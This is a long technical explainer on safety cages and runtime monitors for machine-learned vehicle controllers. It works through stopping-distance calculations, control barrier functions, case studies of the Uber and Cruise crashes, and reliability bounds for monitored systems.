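Reachability analysis calculates every state the machine could reach within a given time, allowing for all the disturbances that engineers consider possible. If the fallback avoids a collision in every case, the starting state is recoverable. This can give a less cautious boundary, but the computation grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables, such as distance and speed, and a trillion for six.

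Engineers can also write the limits by hand and adjust them in simulation. Such limits are easy to explain and take almost no computing time, but nobody has proved that they lie inside the recoverable region.

### From 13 m to 14.5 m

The stopping distance is the edge of the region, so a cage that waits for exactly 13 m works only if it checks continuously. Suppose it checks every 0.1 s, and that the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. In the worst case, the vehicle passes one check just outside the trigger distance and the cage can't act until the next:

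1. Before the next check, the vehicle covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s.
2. The cage demands full braking. During the delay of 0.3 s, the vehicle covers another 10.2 × 0.3 = 3.06 m.
3. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 m to stop.

The total is 14.47 m, so the cage has to trigger at about 14.5 m. If it triggered at 13 m, the vehicle could hit the pedestrian at about 3.8 m/s.

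Most of the extra distance comes from the time between checks. If the cage prevented all acceleration, the trigger distance would still be 14 m, whereas checking every 0.01 s would reduce it to 13.1 m. The calculation assumes that the cage cuts the motor as soon as it commands braking. If the vehicle kept accelerating during the brake delay, the trigger distance would need to be 15.8 m.

On a wet road, the same steps give 21.4 m, so the cage would brake at once for the pedestrian 20 m away, even though the vehicle could just stop in time. The planner has to slow the vehicle earlier to avoid this.

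### Replacing the command or correcting it

A full override ignores the learned controller's command and uses the fallback's instead. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, designed one for a simulated car that turns left across oncoming traffic. A neural network sets the throttle, and a conventional controller operates the brake. Both run continuously, and fixed rules choose between them based on the point where the two cars' paths cross. The brake takes over only if a collision would otherwise be inevitable. During training, the network receives a penalty whenever the brake takes over, so it learns to adjust its speed early enough to avoid triggering it.

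A filter changes the learned controller's command as little as possible. If the learned controller is already braking hard enough, the filter does nothing, and if not, it adds only the missing braking. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that a safe command must meet:

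*(∂h/∂x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α(h(x))*

with these symbols:

- *x*: the state, such as distance and speed
- *u*: the command, such as an acceleration
- *f(x)*: how the state changes without a command
- *g(x)*: how the command affects that change
- *α*: an increasing function with *α(0) = 0*, which engineers choose

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly while the machine is far from the limit, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the limit. Of the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's.

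For the delivery vehicle, *h* can be the distance to spare, *d − v·t − v²/(2a)*. If *α(h)* is *h* per second, the filter allows an acceleration of at most *(h − v)/(t + v/a)*. The table gives the results at 10 m/s on a dry road.

| Distance to pedestrian | Distance to spare, *h* | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17 m | +3.0 m/s² |
| 23 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 7 m | −1.3 m/s² |
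| 16 m | 3 m | −3.0 m/s² |
| 13 m | 0 m | −4.3 m/s² |

The override doesn't intervene until 14.5 m, then brakes at 5 m/s². The filter starts to slow the vehicle at 23 m, gently at first, which is better for the load and the driver behind. But it also intervenes in many situations that the learned controller would have handled by itself a moment later. Engineers can delay the filter's intervention by choosing a steeper *α*. If they double *α*, the filter doesn't require braking until 18 m.

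An override is easier to verify because engineers only have to analyse how the fallback behaves once it has taken over. With a filter, the learned controller still influences the machine during the emergency, and the guarantee depends entirely on the condition being right. For that, the model, *f* and *g*, has to describe the machine correctly, and the state *x* has to be exact. The guarantee also assumes continuous time, so a filter that runs every 0.1 s needs an extra margin, for the same reason as the 14.5 m trigger. The general definition doesn't limit the size of the command. In the example, the required braking never exceeds the 5 m/s² available, but in other designs the filter might issue a command the machine can't carry out. The example also simplifies the brake delay by treating it as extra distance, whereas a full model would include how the brakes respond.

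### When the state estimate is wrong

A learned perception system never supplies the exact state. Dean and colleagues therefore developed a measurement-robust version of the condition, which uses the estimated state and subtracts a safety margin from the left-hand side:

*ε·(A + B·|u|)*

Here *ε* is the largest possible error in the estimate, and *A* and *B* describe how strongly such an error can distort the calculation. The margin grows with the size of the command because a strong command can do more damage if the machine is not in the state the filter assumes. If the delivery vehicle measures a distance of 20 m to the pedestrian but the true distance could be 1 m shorter, the filter must act as if the pedestrian were at 19 m, and it requires 1.7 m/s² instead of 1.3. Miao and colleagues' correction module similarly passes the riskiest plausible state to the controller.

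Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that must keep balancing. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11°), the machine left the safe region with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. The outcome was the same when they estimated the tilt and position from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures.

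The plots show one run of each filter, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it. In the camera experiment, the robust filter allowed for an estimation error of up to 0.2, but the error reached 0.201. The machine stayed safe, though the guarantee didn't cover that moment. Dean and colleagues mention that engineers often let the filter break the condition slightly, with a large penalty in the calculation, so that it always finds a command. This keeps the software running but weakens the guarantee when no safe command exists.

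The hardest part is finding *ε*, because the guarantee requires a bound on the error in every state. Dean and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers mostly report average errors instead. They derive how densely the training examples must cover each part of the safe region, and show that engineers need more examples where the filter tolerates less error. But the bound depends on assumptions about the learned model that would be difficult to verify for a large neural network on a public road.

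Filters of this kind also work with learned controllers, not only learned perception. Dean and colleagues cite work by Cheng and co-authors that uses barrier functions to keep a controller safe while it learns by trial and error. The filter doesn't depend on how the network computes its commands. But someone still has to find a barrier function, and one for a robot arm or a car in traffic has to cover many more variables than distance and speed.

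### Kuutti's virtual safety cages

Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, chose hand-written limits. Their two cages stop a car on a motorway from running into the vehicle ahead. One watches the time headway and the other the time to collision, and each sets a minimum amount of braking. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, give the exact rules:

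| Minimum braking, as a share of the maximum | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1.6 s | Above 2.5 s |
| Rising to 50% | 1.6 to 1.0 s, starting at 20% | 2.5 to 1.5 s, starting at 0% |
| Rising from 50% to 100% | 1.0 to 0.5 s | 1.5 to 1.0 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

The car applies the strongest braking required by either cage or chosen by the neural network. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind a car doing 20 m/s. Its headway of 1.2 s requires 40% braking, and its time to collision of 6 s requires none. If the network is already braking at 60%, the cages do not change the braking.

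The thresholds are the same on dry and slippery roads, even though stopping distances are longer on slippery ones. The team tuned the thresholds in simulation to avoid collisions with as few unnecessary interventions as possible, so the evidence for them comes from tests rather than a proof.

For the first tests, the team trained two networks to imitate a simulated driver. One had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the other had a single layer of 10, which the team chose to get an unsafe controller. The training data covered two hours of driving on dry roads, during which the car ahead never braked harder than 2 m/s². In the tests, roads could be slippery, and about once an hour the car ahead braked at 3 to 6 m/s². Each row in the table covers 10 hours of simulated driving.

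| Network | Collisions | Control steps changed by the cages | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Small, without cages | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Small, with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Small, retrained, with cages | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

Without the cages, the small network began to brake when the car ahead did, but then accelerated until it crashed. The cages prevented the collisions while changing only 360 steps, which add up to 14.4 s, or 0.04% of the driving time. They never had to correct the large network, so the tests don't show whether they would catch the rarer mistakes of a good controller.

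The team retrained the network by adding the interventions to its training data, with the cages' braking as the correct answer. This takes less work than asking a human driver to label every situation, and it reduced the number of interventions by 45%. But the cages still had to correct the retrained network 198 times. This method also can't teach the network about dangers the cages don't measure, such as a cyclist alongside the vehicle.

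In 2021, Kuutti and colleagues used the cages while networks learned to drive by trial and error, with a small penalty for each intervention. A large network trained without cages crashed 30 times during training, while one trained with them never crashed. With the cages switched off for testing, both large networks drove safely in all 120 scenarios. A small network trained without cages crashed in all 120, while one trained with them crashed in none, though its headway fell as low as 0.79 s. This is evidence that training inside a cage doesn't make a controller depend on it, at least for simple car-following with a penalty for interventions. All of these tests took place in a single simulated lane, and the networks and cages received exact distances and speeds, so the results don't cover sensor errors.

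### Braking when it is already too late

A cage also needs a rule for states outside the recoverable region, such as when someone steps in front of a vehicle that can no longer stop. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen if the rule is wrong. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

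The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 s before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 19 m/s.

The software then suppressed braking for 1 s. Uber added this pause because it was worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator in the driver's seat to take over during it. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s². In that case, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The car hit her at about 17 m/s (63 km/h).

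By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s, if the car had reached that deceleration immediately. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left before impact. Limits that make sense for comfort can therefore make an emergency brake too slow if they also apply to it.

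The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake unit had no way to decide which system's command should take priority. Any cage has to solve the same priority problem before it goes on the road.

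Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own brake switched on. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 4.5 m/s in the other three. The brake would have acted 1.4 s before the impact. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real brake might have done worse. The results still show that a cage should brake for a pedestrian even when it can't stop in time.

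The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It concluded that Uber had increased the risk by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it. Uber changed both practices after the crash.

If a pedestrian steps out too close for the delivery vehicle to stop, the cage should still brake fully at once.

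### When pulling over is the wrong response

A car that stays in a traffic lane after a collision may cause another one. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had therefore programmed its cars to pull over after less serious collisions. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for less than 0.1 s, and then drove on to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s.

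Cruise (2024) filed a report on the accident with the California Public Utilities Commission, including an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent traced the second movement to a chain of errors:

- Just before the impact, the laser scanners that supplied the collision detection could see only the woman's raised leg, so the software had the wrong position for her.
- The software therefore classified the frontal collision as a side collision, which called for a pull-over instead of an emergency stop.
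- The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made the software treat the position as unacceptable for stopping.

The car finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. The anti-lock brakes had also reacted 0.23 s after the first contact, when a wheel ran over the woman. The car therefore had physical signs that something was under it, but the software didn't use them when choosing a manoeuvre. Exponent thinks that the initial collision may have been unavoidable, but that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, its client, though this conclusion hardly favours the company.

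A cage can't choose between two safe states more reliably than it can determine the situation. This is unusually hard after a collision, because the person may be too close for the sensors to detect and the sensors may be damaged. The delivery vehicle should therefore stay where it is after any contact until someone has looked underneath. This will sometimes block a street unnecessarily, but that is much less serious than driving over someone.

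### Planning a way out in advance

In some places, stopping immediately is dangerous even if the vehicle hits nothing. Suppose the delivery vehicle is 3 m long and crosses tram tracks that take up 6 m of the road. It needs 13 m to stop from 10 m/s, so if it starts braking with its front between 4 and 13 m from the tracks, it stops at least partly on them.

A planned emergency-stop path solves this. The vehicle always has a complete manoeuvre ready that ends in a safe place, and it takes the next step only if it has found another that starts where that step ends. If it can't find one, it carries out the last one it found. At 13 m from the tracks, the vehicle can either brake fully and stop just in front of them, or brake at about 2.6 m/s² and stop just beyond them. If a van is blocking the road beyond the tracks, only the first manoeuvre is safe, and the vehicle must start braking fully immediately.

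Törngren and colleagues' supervisor works on this principle and always has a route to the roadside ready. However, the plan is only as good as the map and sensor data it is based on. A cage that has to check whether the far side of the tracks is free needs more information than a distance sensor can provide.

Other machines cannot make themselves safe by stopping. If a cage switched off the motors of the simulated Segway, it would fall over. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle at a safe altitude until someone can land it. In level flight, the radius of the circle is *v²/(g·tan φ)*, where *φ* is the tilt angle of the wings. A small fixed-wing drone that flies at 20 m/s with its wings tilted by 30° needs a radius of about 71 m. If it is heading straight for a cliff, the cage has to start the turn at least 71 m away, plus the distance the drone covers while banking.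 Circling is also safe only temporarily. In a wind of 5 m/s, the drone drifts about 110 m during each circle unless it corrects for the wind, and eventually its battery runs out. A state is therefore recoverable only if such a machine has enough energy left to reach a landing place, so the recoverable region shrinks during the flight even if nothing goes wrong.

### Giving control back

Kuutti and colleagues' cages return control to the learned controller as soon as the headway and time to collision are back in the low-risk range. This worked in their simulations, where the cars always kept moving and the danger passed when the car ahead stopped braking. It works badly when the controller hasn't detected a pedestrian.

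Suppose the delivery vehicle's cage brakes at 14.5 m from the pedestrian and releases the brakes once the distance exceeds the trigger distance for the current speed. The trigger distance shrinks quickly as the vehicle slows. By the time the vehicle has slowed to 3.2 m/s, the trigger distance is only 2.5 m, which is about how far away the pedestrian is. The cage would then hand back control, the learned controller would accelerate because it still has not detected the pedestrian, and the cage would brake again. The vehicle would creep towards her in jerks, which nobody would accept even though in theory it never touches her.

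The cage should therefore keep control until the vehicle has stopped and the lane has been clear for a few seconds. If the cage has to intervene again soon after returning control, the learned controller is probably failing in a way that won't pass by itself, and the vehicle should wait for a person. Stricter conditions for returning control cause longer delays, which add up when false alarms are frequent, so the limits for taking and returning control have to be set together.

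Handing control to a person is slower still. About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, Uber's system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took over 3 s later. At 10 m/s, the delivery vehicle would travel 30 m in those 3 s, more than twice its stopping distance on a dry road. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 s before impact. The cage therefore has to stop the vehicle, and a person can then decide when it may drive on.

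## Testing the cage and calculating the remaining risk

A safety cage can prevent a collision, miss one or stop the vehicle for no reason. Engineers have to measure all three outcomes. They also have to test the cage with the learned controller it will protect, since another controller would make different mistakes.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for monitors of learned perception. They give each perception output two scores. The safety score *S* adds up how safe the machine is from then on, and the mission score *M* adds up how much of its job it gets done. The measures are averages over the operational design domain, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

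- Safety Gain = average of (*S* with the monitor − *S* without it)
- Residual Hazard = average of (*S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor)
- Availability Cost = average of (*M* without the monitor − *M* with it)

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total hazard that perception errors cause without a monitor. Suppose the delivery vehicle would hit someone on 20 of 1,000 trips without its cage. The cage prevents 15 of these collisions, but it also ends 100 harmless trips halfway. If a trip without a collision scores 1 for safety and a completed trip scores 1 for the mission, the Safety Gain is 0.015 and the Residual Hazard 0.005. The Availability Cost is 0.05, ignoring the 20 dangerous trips. (These figures are illustrative.)

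Nobody can calculate everything that might follow from one camera image, so in practice engineers use a labelled test set and a simple scoring rule. Guérin and colleagues tried different rules in three experiments, and the choice of rule changed the results a lot.

| Experiment | What the rule counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, monitor using the network's own signals | Wrong answers detected | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
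| Photographs, monitor using a separate network | Wrong answers detected | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Braking for a pedestrian | Detection errors found | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Braking for a pedestrian | Collisions prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Unsafe landing zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone landing | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

In the first experiment, a network sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the team changed the brightness of test images to provoke errors. The first monitor did no better than rejecting answers at random, despite a Safety Gain of 0.074. The network was wrong on about 32.5% of the images, so the monitor detected 23% of the wrong answers (0.074/0.325), but it also rejected 23% of the correct ones (0.154/0.675). The second monitor rejected 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the correct ones,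 which is only slightly better than chance.

The second experiment used the CARLA simulator to test a scene in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The team ran the scene 53 times with artificial faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost too much contrast or if an object appeared implausibly suddenly. In the frame-by-frame evaluation, it found about three-quarters of the detection errors with few false alarms. In the evaluation of the car's behavior, it prevented half of the collisions but reduced driving time by 80%. The loss was much larger here because a false alarm in a single frame stops the car, so the driving time in every later frame is lost too.

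The simulated car stopped instantly and never drove on, so the experiment overstates both how well the monitor can brake and how disruptive a false alarm is. The experiment was also small. The figures work out to only eight collisions, and the monitor prevented four of them. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 16% and 84%.

The third experiment tested the choice of an emergency landing zone for a drone over a city, using 420 images, some of them distorted. The monitor rechecked each candidate zone at higher resolution and rejected any that contained a road or a building. It found 80.5% of the unsafe zones but removed only about a third of the hazard, because it also rejected safe zones, and when no zone was left the drone opened its parachute wherever it was. This made the Safety Gain negative for some images. False alarms can therefore harm people even in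 an emergency landing, where Availability Cost doesn't matter.

### Why most interventions may be needless

Dangerous situations are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more needless interventions than useful ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of the learned controller's decisions is hazardous. The cage detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Of a million decisions, 100 are hazardous and 999,900 are harmless:

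- correct interventions: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- missed hazards: 5
- needless interventions: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Less than 1% of the safety cage's interventions are justified. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, a million decisions take about 28 hours, and the vehicle brakes unnecessarily about once every 10 seconds.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% prevents four more accidents in the 28 hours but does not reduce the 10,000 needless interventions. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the interventions to be justified. At one in a million, the vehicle would brake needlessly about once in 28 hours, which might still be too often for a delivery service.

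One way to reduce false braking is to brake only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce a rate of 1% to one in a million. But false alarms, like other perception errors, tend to persist from one check to the next, so the improvement is much smaller. Waiting for two more checks also takes 0.2 s, during which the vehicle travels another 2 m. Engineers have to add those 2 m to the trigger distance, which brings more harmless objects within range.

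### Harm from needless braking

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded an investigation into emergency brakes on lorries from Daimler Trucks North America. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the braking system may misidentify an object and stop the lorry unexpectedly. The investigators reviewed 347 reports from an estimated 250,000 lorries. Of these reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce the speed by 5 mph (2.2 m/s).

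NHTSA has not confirmed that the suspected defect caused all of these incidents. It did find that another supplier's brake, on the same lorry models, had a significantly lower claim rate than Daimler's own versions. This suggests needless braking depends partly on the design. But the comparison is incomplete without the number of collisions each brake prevented, since a brake that rarely acts will also draw few complaints.

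Cars have similar problems. Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 because a fault in the front-camera software could trigger the brakes. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) links four rear-end crashes to the fault. An earlier investigation covered the Nissan Rogue, for which Claims Journal (2019) reports more than 840 complaints, 14 crashes and five injuries.

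Needless braking can also be fairly harmless. NHTSA closed an investigation into nearly 695,000 Teslas after reports dropped sharply following software updates. According to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), nobody had reported a crash or an injury. However, the case is weak evidence about emergency brakes. The Brake Report, a trade publication, notes that these complaints concerned driver-assistance functions such as adaptive cruise control, which NHTSA distinguishes from automatic emergency braking.

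The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a car is following 8 m behind the delivery vehicle, with both travelling at 10 m/s. The car's driver takes 1 s to react, and both vehicles brake at 5 m/s². If a false alarm stops the delivery vehicle completely, the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s. If the cage releases the brakes after reducing the speed by 2.2 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 2.2 m and the vehicles don't collide.

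Releasing the brakes early conflicts with the rule that the cage should keep control until the vehicle has stopped. The cage could make an exception when its own sensor no longer detects an obstacle, because a real pedestrian would usually still be there. But if the sensor briefly loses a real pedestrian, the cage releases the brakes when it shouldn't. The designers have to decide whether that mistake is worse than continuing to brake for an obstacle that isn't there, given the roads the vehicle will use. If the vehicle is moving slowly in a side street, being hit from behind is probably less harmful than hitting a pedestrian.

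### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose the learned controller issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the cage fails on one demand in 100. (A demand is a situation in which the cage has to act.) The vehicle then causes harm once every 100,000 hours:

*1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000*

The calculation is correct only if the cage fails on one in 100 of the demands that this controller produces. Popov and Strigini (2010) examined this dependence in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*. Engineers already knew not to assume that two parallel versions of a program fail independently. Popov and Strigini argue that a main component with a checker has the same difficulties and some subtler ones.

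The table shows how the failure rate of an unchanged cage can vary. The delivery vehicle's cage stops for every upright pedestrian but misses one in five people lying in the road. The columns show three versions of the learned controller.

| Per 100,000 hours | Original | Retrained, no new errors | Retrained, some new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright pedestrians the controller misses | 95 | 5 | 5 |
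| People lying in the road it misses | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All dangerous commands | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Share of demands on which the cage fails | 1% | 10% | 13% |
| Collisions | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle column, training has removed 90% of the controller's errors, but only errors the cage would have corrected. The vehicle is as safe as before, although the share of errors the cage fails to correct is now ten times higher. Engineers comparing versions should therefore count the remaining collisions rather than rely on the cage's success rate.

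In the last column, the controller alone is still 85% safer than the original, but the vehicle with the cage has twice as many collisions. This can happen only if training adds errors that the cage misses or makes existing errors of that kind more frequent. An engineer who assumed that the cage still fails on 1% of demands would predict 0.15 collisions instead of 2.

### When a safer controller makes the vehicle less safe

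Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA. The team, from the University of Florence and City, University of London, trained a neural network to drive by trial and error and saved five versions during training. The monitor, which was the same for all five, tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and conventional software and triggered the brakes when the car came too close to one.

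Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and included four random variations of each combination. The first run of each scenario had no monitor and ended when the car crashed or arrived. The team recorded the controller's actions and then replayed the run with the monitor on. The team let the monitor brake only in the last 2 s before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm would have slowed the car and changed the rest of the run. In this set-up, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause any.

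The table compares the second and fifth versions. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

| | Second version | Fifth version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | −42% |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% | |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | +4% |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 | −26% |
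| Coverage | 75% | 60% | |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 | +18% |

With twice as many vehicles, the training removed about 0.21 crashes per km that the monitor would have prevented and added 0.03 that it could not prevent. The controller therefore crashed less often on its own but more often with the monitor. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, the fifth version with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per km. Applying the coverage measured on the second version to the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

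Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each version had 600 runs at each level of traffic, with at most one crash per run. By a rough calculation, the fall in coverage is much too large to be chance, but an 18% rise in the remaining crashes could be. With the monitor, the fifth version did worse than the second at all four levels, which makes chance less likely. Training still helped overall, since the fifth version was safer than the first with or without the monitor.

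The car was also far from roadworthy. Even the best version crashed about once every 3 km without the monitor, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4 to 1% of frames, or about once every 10 to 25 s. Some of these may have been early warnings of a real crash, because the team counted any alarm more than 2 s before a crash as false. The team presents the result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common in real vehicles. A safety argument therefore cannot assume that the effect never happens.

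The team concludes that engineers have to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part. Manufacturers who retrain their networks on data from the road would have to do this often. This is much more work than the often recommended method of testing the cage once and the controller after each update.

The team also asks whether training a controller on the monitor's alarms would make the effect worse. Kuutti and colleagues trained networks this way, using their cages' braking as the correct answer. Such training removes the errors the cage already handles, so coverage is likely to fall. This does no harm in itself, but a drop in interventions then shows only that the errors the cage can detect have become rarer.

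### Shared causes

Some conditions make the learned controller and the cage fail at the same time. Suppose that 5% of the controller's dangerous commands have a cause that also disables the cage, such as heavy spray that both blinds the camera and confuses the distance sensor. In the other 95%, the cage still fails once in 100. The share of dangerous commands that lead to harm is then

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595*

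With one dangerous command every 1,000 hours, the vehicle causes harm about once in 17,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. Halving the cage's own failure rate would extend this only to about 18,000 hours. Even a cage with no faults of its own would reach at most 20,000 hours, so a sensor that works in spray is a better use of the money.

Two components can tend to fail together because some situations are harder for both, even if nothing disables either one. Suppose two obstacle detectors each miss 10% of obstacles in fog and none in clear air, and that 10% of obstacles appear in fog. Each then misses 1% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates would give one obstacle in 10,000 missed by both. But if their misses within fog are independent, both miss 1% of the obstacles there, so the true figure is one in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that engineers never assume independent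 failures, and that they use experimental data where possible to estimate how strongly failures correlate. Separate hardware and sensors reduce the correlation, but they don't remove the part caused by conditions that are hard for both components, such as fog.

### A cage that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Littlewood had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system had two channels, either of which could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The other was hard-wired and much simpler.

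For the simple channel, *B*, Littlewood and Rushby replace the probability of failing on a demand with the probability that it is imperfect. Perfect means that it would never have a critical failure, however long it ran. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if the complex channel, *A*, fails and *B* fails too. A perfect *B* never fails, so *B* must be imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect *B* fails every time *A* does.
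3. Whether *B* is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand, so it reveals nothing about whether *A* will fail on this one.

The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most

*p_A × p_B*

where *p_A* is the probability that *A* fails on a demand and *p_B* is the probability that *B* is imperfect. With two ordinary channels, the third step doesn't work, because a failure of *A* suggests that the demand is a hard one, and *B* is then more likely to fail as well.

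Nobody knows *p_A* and *p_B* exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If *A* fails in a test, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a third number, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both. In the worst case, such a fault makes the system fail on every demand:

*P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B*

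Here *P_A* and *P_B* are the assessor's estimates if there is no common fault. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, *P_A* is 1 in 1,000 and *P_B* is 1 in 100. The bound is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from *C*. If *P_A* and *P_B* were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in estimating the probability of imperfection, but they consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple channel after thorough analysis. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the reasoning to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

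A learned controller with a cage is slightly different from the reactor, because the controller drives all the time and only the cage can demand a stop. For such monitored systems, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound:

*rate of harm ≤ M + F_A × P_B*

where *F_A* is the controller's rate of dangerous failures and *M* the rate of failures from parts that both share. With one dangerous command every 1,000 hours and a 1% chance that the cage is imperfect, the second term is again one failure in 100,000 hours. But the 1% now has a different meaning. It is the probability that the cage has any flaw that could let a dangerous command through. Since the bound already assumes that a flawed cage misses everything, retraining the controller does not affect this figure. Engineers would only have to measure *F_A* again.

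This would avoid the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found, but few cages qualify. Their monitor failed to prevent at least 24% of the crashes, so it was certainly imperfect and doesn't lower the bound. The delivery vehicle's cage can't qualify as a whole either, because it misses some people who are lying in the road. Engineers might claim that its comparison of distance with threshold is perfect, because it is short enough to prove correct. How well the distance signal represents the danger varies from one demand to the next, and Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a matter of reliability rather than perfection. The signal's contribution therefore still depends on the situations the controller gets into.

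A 1997 incident shows why it matters which property a monitor checks. An American Airlines Airbus stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor, working as its designers had specified, treated such rates as impossible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. It reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

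In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled the pumps could no longer send its commands. An independent monitor could detect the low fuel level, but the warning system used its signal only if both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They think a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably without false alarms.

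The bound for false alarms has the same form, but only the cage can cause them. If a false alarm could do serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby think the probability that the cage is imperfect with respect to false alarms might have to be as low as one in a million. This requirement would be looser if tests showed that even an imperfect cage rarely raises false alarms, or if the cage's response did little harm, as when it gently reduces speed.

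### What tests can show about rare failures

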